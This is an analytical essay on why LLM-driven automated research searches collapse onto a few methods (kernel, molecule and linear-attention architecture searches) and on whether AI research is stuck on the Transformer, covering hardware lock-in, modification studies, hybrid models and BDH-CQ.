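The kernel runs suggest how collapse happens. The researchers recorded 186 occasions on which a run first tried a new method and counted how many more kernels the run wrote using it. The median was 59 when the first attempt beat the run's best kernel, 5 when it was up to twice as slow as that kernel, and 1 when it was slower still. How much a run used a method therefore depended largely on how fast the first implementation was, and first implementations are often poor.

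Continuing with an idea that did badly at first could lead to a faster kernel. In one run, the first kernel to use the expert's method was almost four times slower than the best so far. After 63 more attempts, the run had a kernel that took 66 per cent of the time the expert's kernel took. A rule that accepts only immediate improvements would have discarded the method after its first attempt.

One system, PiEvo, keeps an explicit list of principles and revises it when results differ from its predictions. This method can also fail, because a principle that gives consistently poor results produces no surprises and so is not revised. In one PiEvo run, about 90 per cent of the last 1,000 attempts followed a single strategy, building large rings, and the best score stayed at 3.90.

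### How much depends on the thresholds

The rate of collapse depends on thresholds that have no obvious right value. Of 82 kernel runs, 49 met all three conditions, one of which was that the plateau leave at least 30 per cent of the budget unspent. Raising that threshold to 50 per cent reduces the number to 36, and lowering it to 20 per cent increases it to 55. Two molecule runs narrowly failed a condition, one with 3.01 effective scaffolds and the other with 29.5 per cent of its budget left.

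Changing the limit on effective methods from 1.5 to 3 moves the kernel count only between 47 and 50, because almost every run narrows. Of the 80 runs with the four main models, 79 ended with at most two effective methods, including 15 that came close to the expert or beat it. On a simpler control kernel, 19 of 20 runs narrowed in the same way, and all of them beat the expert. Successful searches also narrow, because they concentrate on what works, so the verdict for kernels depends almost entirely on the gap and the plateau.

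The gap in turn depends on the reference. For molecules and for the larger network, the reference is the best solution that earlier researchers found in 100 runs. Most single runs will fall short of that solution even if the search works properly, although the thresholds allow for some shortfall.

A large gap can also mean that the model lacks skill. For one kernel, Claude Sonnet 5's versions took on average 24 per cent less time to run than the expert's, while GPT-5.4's best versions were 28 times slower than the expert's. GPT-5.4 may have been stuck on a bad principle or unable to write a fast kernel on any principle.

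The best evidence that some runs were stuck is that a hint improved the results. When the researchers told DeepSeek V4 Flash the principle behind the reference molecules, without showing it any of them, its average best score rose from 4.00 to 4.70, and all five runs matched the reference. The model could therefore design such molecules but had not tried the right kind.

### Higher temperature, more models and better hints

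A common remedy for a stalled search is to make the proposals more varied. Ran and colleagues tried this on the molecule task. They raised the *temperature* (which makes a model's choices more random), asked for more proposals that ignored earlier candidates, added web search and used several models.

| Change to the search | Runs | Average best score | Runs that met all three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
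| None | 20 | 4.03 | 16 |
| More proposals that ignore earlier candidates | 20 | 4.05 | 14 |
| Web search | 20 | 4.11 | 9 |
| Higher temperature | 15 | 4.09 | 8 |
| Two language models | 5 | 4.17 | 4 |
| Several models, one trained during the search | 5 | 4.29 | 0 |

The researchers call the benefits limited and inconsistent, and the scores support this, since only four of the 65 modified runs exceeded 4.6. But web search cut the number of clear cases from 16 to 9 (last column), a larger effect than their summary suggests. Variety seems to have prevented some collapses without leading the search to the best molecules.

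Supplying a better principle helped some searches and hurt others. When the models were given the principle from the start, Claude Sonnet 5's average rose from 3.98 to 4.62 and GPT-5.4's from 4.05 to 4.26, while Qwen3.5's fell from 4.09 to 4.02. In kernel searches, naming the expert's method at the start improved 14 of 46 runs and worsened 21, and the final kernels were about 20 per cent slower on average. A vague warning that the search might have settled too early worked better, improving 28 of 48 runs and worsening 12.

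The models could often adopt the named method but not implement it well. This fits the pattern of first attempts, in which a good principle looks bad because its first kernel is poor. A language-model search can therefore fail to use knowledge that its designers explicitly gave it.

### Sixteen agents with different backgrounds

Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, report more success with variety. Their 16 agents all used the same model, GPT-6 Astra, but each had a profile of about 2,000 words on a different field, such as Bayesian filtering, cache design or dynamical systems. The profile described the field's main equations, typical mistakes and ways of testing an idea. Each agent kept private notes and could read a shared record of proposals and results.

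In each of the team's 80 turns, an agent proposed a change to a layer, two reviewers checked it, and another agent wrote the code. The program then trained a network with about 150 million weights and scored it. Reviewers or tests stopped some proposals, so the search scored only 63 designs.

After every agent had taken one turn, the program chose the next agent by the highest value of

*A_i* = *r̄_i* + 0.25 √(ln *N* / *N_i*).

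Here *r̄_i* is the agent's average reward, *N_i* is the number of turns it has had, and *N* is the team's total. Each turn's weight halves after every 32 completed turns. The reward is the amount by which a design beats the best one known when the turn began, or zero if it doesn't.

The second term favours agents that have had few turns. If *N* is 16, an agent with one turn gets a bonus of 0.42 and an agent with four turns gets 0.21, so the latter needs an average reward 0.21 higher to be chosen. Rewards that large were probably rare, because if the turns had run one after another, the rewards would have added up to the final best score, 1.04. The rule therefore probably gave even unsuccessful agents regular turns.

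The search started from Gated DeltaNet-2, a recent human design, and its best result was Context-First DeltaNet. Like DeltaNet, this design has a memory matrix *S* that returns a value for each key *k*. It adds a vector *m* that contributes the same amount whatever the key, much like the intercept in a straight-line fit. Without the gates and some scaling factors, the update for a new value *v* is:

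1. Calculate the error of the joint prediction, *δ* = *v* − (*Sk* + *cm*).
2. Correct the vector first: *m*_new = *m* + *cδ*.
3. Correct the matrix with what remains: *S*_new = *S* + (1 − *c*²)*δk*ᵀ.

If *c* is 0.3, the vector's correction removes 9 per cent of the error and the matrix handles the other 91 per cent. In the full design, the vector's share starts below 1 per cent and can't exceed about 16 per cent, though small corrections can add up over thousands of tokens.

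Four agents contributed to the design. One added the vector, drawing on a similar idea in a recent paper by human researchers. Two others refined how the memory uses keys and scales its corrections. Experiments with a later version showed that correcting the matrix first improved text prediction but weakened reasoning and retrieval, so an agent with a background in predictive representations reversed the order.

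With 1.3 billion weights and equal training computation, Context-First DeltaNet had a higher average score than Gated DeltaNet-2 in every category. Its accuracy was 54.5 per cent on common-sense questions, compared with 52.7 for Gated DeltaNet-2, and 33.4 per cent on retrieval from real documents, compared with 32.5. The original Gated DeltaNet scored 53.7 and 33.2 on the same tests, so the lead over the best human design in the comparison is under one point on both. Each architecture had only one training run.

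### What each part of the team contributed

Liu and colleagues repeated the search without the profiles, without the private memory, and with equal turns for all agents. The last column shows how often a new design beat the one it was based on.

| Team | Best search score | Designs that beat their predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| Full team | 1.04 | 9 of 41 |
| No profiles | 0.54 | 12 of 42 |
| No private memory | 0.56 | 5 of 32 |
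| Equal turns | 0.76 | 15 of 46 |

The team without profiles found its best design on turn 22 and made no progress in the remaining 58, while the full team found its best on turn 68. The researchers conclude that varied backgrounds help a search escape local minima. But each team was run only once, and the full team's advantage lies in its best design, which is the result most exposed to luck. Its designs beat their predecessors 22 per cent of the time, more often than those of the team without private memory (16 per cent) but less often than those of the team without profiles (29 per cent) or the team with equal turns (33 per cent).

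The search score also exaggerated that design's quality. The score combined text prediction, common-sense questions and retrieval of a fact hidden in a long text. About three-quarters of the 1.04 came from retrieval, based on the weights implied by the published scores. To save time, the search showed each network the first token of the answer and checked only whether it could predict the rest. By this measure, retrieval rose from 28.9 per cent for Gated DeltaNet-2 to 50.0 per cent for that design. When the networks had to write the whole answer, it rose only from 25.8 to 29.8 per cent.

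On the easiest retrieval task, with texts of about 4,000 tokens, Context-First DeltaNet scored 98 per cent during the search but 1 per cent in the full test. Gated DeltaNet-2 scored 25 per cent during the search and 19 per cent in the full test. The ablations all use the search score, so part of the full team's lead may come from a design that happened to suit the search-time test.

### Whether the two studies conflict

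Variety did little for the molecule searches but appears to have helped the team of 16, perhaps because the team gave unusual ideas more chance to develop. In the molecule searches, higher temperature and web search made proposals more varied, but the search still concentrated on whatever scored well early. The team guaranteed every agent a first turn, gave neglected agents a bonus and let each agent return to its own unfinished ideas. This resembles a quality-diversity archive, which protects weak but unusual candidates until they have had time to improve.

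The ablations fit this explanation. The team that had profiles but no private memory did about as badly as the team without profiles, so varied backgrounds alone were not enough. Ran and colleagues likewise concluded that a search has to develop alternative principles as well as generate them.

Other explanations are possible. GPT-6 Astra is a stronger model than those in the molecule study, where the benefit of a hint varied greatly between models. The profiles also contained a lot of published knowledge, which made them closer to hints than to random variation. Any improvement they brought therefore came partly from existing human knowledge.

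The two studies also set different standards for success. A molecule search counted as stuck if it remained well below a known solution. Nobody knows the best possible linear-attention layer, so the team could have improved on Gated DeltaNet-2 while still exploring only a few principles and falling far short of the best design. Running the same team several times on the molecule and kernel tasks, which have reference solutions, would test whether its organisation prevents collapse.

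## Whether the field is stuck on the Transformer

Liu and colleagues reserved turns for neglected agents so that one promising design would not dominate the search. AI research as a whole has no such rule. Researchers choose what to try, and companies decide which results deserve a large training run. Since 2017, both have concentrated on the Transformer, which alternates layers of standard attention with small networks that process each token separately. Some researchers believe this architecture is a local optimum and that the field is stuck there.

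### What the claim means

A design's performance depends partly on what people have invested in it, including training runs, tuning, software, chips and engineers who know its faults. Let P(*X*, *I*) be the performance of design *X* after investment *I*. The Transformer, *T*, has received *I_T*, and an alternative, *A*, has received a much smaller amount, *I_A*. The claim is that some *A* exists for which

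P(*A*, *I_A*) < P(*T*, *I_T*) and P(*A*, *I_T*) > P(*T*, *I_T*).

There must also be a valley between the two designs. If each small investment in *A* paid for itself, somebody would keep making them.

| Alternative with its present investment | Alternative with the Transformer's investment | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Better | The Transformer is a local optimum |
| Worse | Worse | The field is right to pass the alternative over |
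| Better | Better | The field hasn't tried the alternative, or is slow to switch |

A valley can arise because designs improve at different rates as training runs grow. Suppose that at 10^18 operations a new design needs four times as much computation as the Transformer to reach the same error, and that this ratio halves with every tenfold increase in scale. The two designs need equal computation at 10^20 operations, and the new one needs only a quarter as much at 10^22. A group that can run only the smallest test will drop the new design.

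A decisive test of whether the field is stuck on the Transformer would give an alternative as much tuning, scaling and hardware development as the Transformer has had, but nobody will fund that on a hunch. There would be weaker evidence that the field is stuck if a design narrowed the gap with the Transformer as its scale or tuning increased, or if a rejected design succeeded once suitable hardware arrived. There would be evidence against it if alternatives kept losing after careful tuning, or if a series of small changes, each worthwhile on its own, led away from the Transformer. No result can rule out every alternative, because nobody has thought of most of them.

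### Chips, software and money

Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) describes one cause of lock-in. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the methods by 1989, but the processors of the time were bad at the large matrix multiplications that deep networks need. The field accepted these networks only after researchers began training them on graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

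So a design can lose for decades and then win when the hardware changes. It is harder to identify a design that is losing today but would win on different hardware. Hooker discusses capsule networks, an alternative to convolutional networks meant to handle rotated objects better. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the chips that train modern networks. That slowness puts them at a disadvantage, but they might lose without it too, and Hooker acknowledges how hard it is to know what would have happened on different hardware.

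By her figures, a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers favour operations they expect people to keep using. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for Transformers could hold back text diffusion, in which a model repeatedly revises a whole passage instead of adding one token at a time. Text diffusion is a weak example, because many text diffusion models are Transformers. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that algorithms also influence hardware, because researchers who write algorithms for chips that don't yet exist help create a market for those chips.

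DeltaNet, the linear-attention layer that ASI-Arch started from, is a better recent example. The version published in 2021 updated its memory one token at a time, which leaves most of a graphics chip idle. In 2024 Songlin Yang and colleagues worked out how to process many tokens at once without changing the layer's update rule, which made DeltaNet practical for larger language models.

Investment also helps keep the field on its current approach. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that this approach has a large head start in expertise and capital. To show the scale, it notes that Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, grew about thirtyfold in five years. Because unproven alternatives are riskier and take longer to pay off, the report expects the current approach to keep attracting the vast majority of research investment as long as it continues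 to deliver progress.

Some direct evidence indicates that research has narrowed. In 2020 Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos measured the variety of topics in AI preprints and found that it had stopped growing. Research involving companies was less varied but more influential than academic research. However, their data predate the boom in language models and cover AI in general. Narrowing also doesn't prove that the field has made a mistake, since the successful kernel searches narrowed too.

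### Llion Jones and Yann LeCun

At a conference in October 2025, Llion Jones, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the Transformer, compared AI research to a search that exploits too much and explores too little. "We are almost certainly in that situation right now in the AI industry," he said, according to VentureBeat. He blamed pressure from investors and competition among researchers, who have to assume that three or four other groups are working on the same idea.

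Jones's historical example is the period before 2017, when researchers kept adjusting recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time. The Transformer then made much of that work irrelevant. But the example doesn't show a local optimum, because researchers did not have to accept worse results to reach the better design they had overlooked. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer already reported better translations than earlier systems, with a fraction of the training computation. Jones could therefore be right that the field should explore more even if the Transformer is not a local optimum.

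Jones is more moderate than some headlines suggest. In MUIP's *Beyond the Transformer* (2026), an account of a talk he gave in March, he denies having become "anti-Transformer" and sees enormous value in further work on the architecture. He recommends that companies give a small subset of their teams 5 to 10 per cent freedom to research without pressure. He has a commercial interest in the question, because his company, Sakana AI, develops alternatives.

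Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks who left Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own company, is often cited for the same view, but he objects to the training objective of current language models. In January 2025 he predicted that they would remain useful for three to five years. He argues that predicting the next word can't teach a system enough about the physical world, and he wants networks to predict abstract descriptions of what will happen next. A Transformer can be trained to do this. V-JEPA 2, the video model in Li's winning dashcam design, is a Transformer that came from LeCun's research programme at Meta.

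### Most modifications don't help

Researchers have proposed many changes to the Transformer, but most users have adopted few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 of these changes in one codebase and tested them on models with about 223 million weights. Most made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were usually minor, added weights or slowed the network down, or had been developed in the codebase used for the tests.

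That last group suggests a small-scale form of lock-in, in which an idea works best in the software its inventors used. The researchers also kept the training settings fixed, which could put unusual designs at a disadvantage. To check this, they tried 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two improved on its first result, and none matched the ordinary Transformer.

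Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications. They trained a model with 1.2 billion weights for each modification, using 23 billion tokens, and compared average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that two modifications were significantly better than the baseline and five were significantly worse. One of the two better modifications, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion weights in all three attempts.

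The other, Softpick, sets small attention weights to exactly zero and gained 0.9 points. Even this gain is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues estimated the noise from only three baseline runs. Their more cautious test, which compares three Softpick runs with those three, gives a p-value of 0.005, but multiplying by 19 to allow for all the comparisons raises it to 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Softpick also beat the baseline at 3 billion weights, as did the six other promising modifications tested at that size. But all seven were compared with the same single baseline run, so if that run scored low by chance, they would all have looked better than they were.

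These studies are good evidence that the Transformer is hard to improve with small changes. They don't show whether it is a local optimum or the best design possible, because small changes would rarely help in either case. Zhao and colleagues also deliberately left out designs that replace attention with linear attention or similar layers. Their shared settings suited a standard Transformer, so a modification that needs different settings would look worse than it is.

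A general-purpose design may also be a compromise. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) describes a method for adapting a Transformer to a particular dataset. Replacing standard functions inside the network often improved learning speed and accuracy substantially, but the best replacements differed between tasks. The benefits might disappear with more data.

### A few large changes

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, asked which inventions had made language models more efficient to train. They compared Transformers with an LSTM, the leading kind of recurrent network before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern Transformer to reach a fairly high level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that the switch to Transformers brought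 a 352-fold gain in efficiency, and that a better balance between model size and data brought a further 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold improvement that the researchers could reconstruct.

These figures are extrapolated a very long way, from experiments whose largest network had 29 million weights. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which analysed published results instead of running new experiments, estimated that the Transformer gave about a sevenfold gain, or 20 per cent of the total. But if Gundlach and colleagues are even roughly right, a field that made only small refinements would have missed most of the progress. The field did adopt the Transformer, and could do so easily because its advantage is visible in small networks. A design that starts behind and overtakes only at a large scale would be much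 harder to find.

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained ten architectures at a range of sizes and found that the best one changed with scale. Small tests can therefore reject good designs, which is a premise of the argument for lock-in. However, the ordinary Transformer scaled best overall, though it didn't lead at every size, so none of the rivals tested was a better design that the field had overlooked.

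Gundlach and colleagues' results also suggest roughly how large a handicap a new design might face. The smaller refinements they measured, such as better activation functions and optimizers, improved efficiency less than tenfold in total. An alternative could therefore look several times less efficient than the Transformer just because nobody has refined it yet. Unsuitable chips or software could add to this handicap.

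### Hybrids as a gradual route

Developers have begun to move away from the pure Transformer with no obvious drop in performance along the way. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* (Dubach, 2026) noted in March that hybrid models were already in production. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, uses Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers and standard attention in the fourth, and its Qwen3.5 models of 2026 have a similar design. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear uses the same three-to-one ratio, with a layer related to Gated DeltaNet. The hybrid versions of IBM's Granite 4.0 have nine Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer.

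Standard attention stores something for every earlier token, so it can retrieve exact details, but its memory use grows with the length of the text. A linear layer's memory has a fixed size, but it must overwrite old information. Using standard attention in only one layer in four cuts the memory that grows with the text by about three quarters.

A developer can change the proportion of attention layers a little at a time, keep the same chips and training methods, and test the result at each stage. The proportion acts like the fourth component in the earlier example, an extra choice that opens a path between designs. This is the best evidence against the claim that the field is stuck on the *pure* Transformer. It is much weaker evidence about alternatives that would need different chips or a different way of learning, since a hybrid still consists of stacked layers that gradient descent trains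 to predict the next token.

Some developers have returned to standard attention after trying alternatives. The Chinese company MiniMax used linear attention in seven of every eight layers of the models it released in early 2025, but its M2 model, released that October, uses standard attention throughout. Its engineers said that hybrids had matched standard attention on common benchmarks but showed weaknesses in multi-step reasoning at larger scale. They also found the software for linear attention less mature. The reasoning weaknesses suggest that standard attention really was better for their purpose, while the immature software is the kind of handicap that Hooker described.

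### Pathway's BDH-CQ

The company Pathway claims to have a more radical alternative. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) report in *BDH-CQ* that a model with 150 million weights solved 29.5 per cent of the 400 public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles, with two attempts at each. In each task the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns one into the other, then apply it to a new grid. BDH-CQ stores the examples in a memory of fixed size, then repeatedly updates an internal workspace before answering, without writing out its reasoning in words. Many larger models score much higher, so the main claim is about cost, which Pathway puts at $0.0007 per task.

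The same paper gives a cost of $0.0027 per task for a run with the same score, and does not explain the difference. BDH-CQ costs either about an eleventh or about a third as much as a small OpenAI model that scored 34.2 per cent, depending on which figure is used. Pathway acknowledges that the other models' costs may reflect the prices companies charge for general-purpose models, whereas it calculated its own from hardware time for a model trained on puzzles.

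Outside researchers reproduced the score, though they were co-authors of the paper and had no access to the model's weights. According to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*, Łukasz Kaiser, another of the Transformer's inventors, said he had replicated the result too. These reports support the score but not the explanation for it. Pathway keeps the exact update rules and training recipe secret, and the paper does not compare BDH-CQ with a Transformer of the same size trained on the same data.

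The earlier Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) shows why that comparison matters. It attracted wide attention in 2025 for scoring 41 per cent on the same public tasks with 27 million weights and a design inspired by the brain. In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports replacing HRM's network with an ordinary Transformer of the same size. The Transformer came within about five points of HRM without any tuning. Most of the benefit came from repeatedly refining the answer, which either network could do.

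Small Transformers can be cheap as well. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in just 70 cents*, the blogger mvakde reports training one from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. The two results may not be comparable, because BDH-CQ, unlike HRM, did not train on examples from the evaluation tasks. But until someone trains a Transformer under BDH-CQ's conditions, BDH-CQ's result can't show that its architecture is responsible for the low cost. Pathway also says that early experiments with up to 600 billion weights show improvement with scale similar to that of Transformers, but it has not published the measurements.

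### What automated research might change

Agents could make it easier to leave the Transformer by reducing the work needed to judge an alternative fairly. An unusual layer often looks bad because nobody has written fast code for it, but language models can now write some GPU kernels that beat an expert's. If an agent could do in a few days what took three years for DeltaNet, software would be a much smaller obstacle. Agents can also return to abandoned ideas. In *GitSwarm* (2026), a large group of agents improved a variant of the Transformer over 72 hours. The final design built on 24 saved versions of the code, each by a different agent, and used an idea that had failed earlier in the search.

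People chose a Transformer or a variant of one as the starting point for all three of *GitSwarm*'s architecture tasks. Agents also propose ideas from the existing literature, most of which now concerns Transformers, and they return to familiar methods when a problem is unfamiliar. The rules of a search can add further bias. Liu and colleagues rejected any layer whose training steps took at least 1.2 times as long as the baseline's, and required a form that chips could compute in parallel. These rules are sensible for saving money, but they favor designs that suit existing hardware, a bias known as the hardware lottery, and would have excluded DeltaNet in its original form.

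The score also affects which designs a search finds. When Liu and colleagues ran a second search that rewarded only text prediction, the winning layer predicted the final words of passages much better than the main search's winner, but did worse on common-sense questions and retrieval. Karpathy's autoresearch also uses a text-prediction score. Many agents optimising the same score may therefore miss designs that are better at other tasks.

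Automation could increase the number of experiments on alternatives to the Transformer while reducing their share of the total. Suppose researchers run 100 experiments a year, ten of them on alternatives. If agents raise the total to 1,000 but devote only 2 per cent to alternatives, the number of such experiments doubles to 20 while their share falls from 10 to 2 per cent. The extra experiments would help if good alternatives show their advantage in small tests, as the Transformer did. If the advantage appears only at large scale, somebody still has to commit a large training run to a design that does worse in small tests, and generating ideas more cheaply doesn't reduce the cost of that run.

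To test whether agents can make such a leap, researchers could train a language model only on text from before 2017, give it the recurrent networks of the time, and see whether it arrives at anything like the Transformer. Success would be strong evidence that agents can leave a dominant design, but failure would be harder to interpret, because a model trained on so much less text might just be worse at research.
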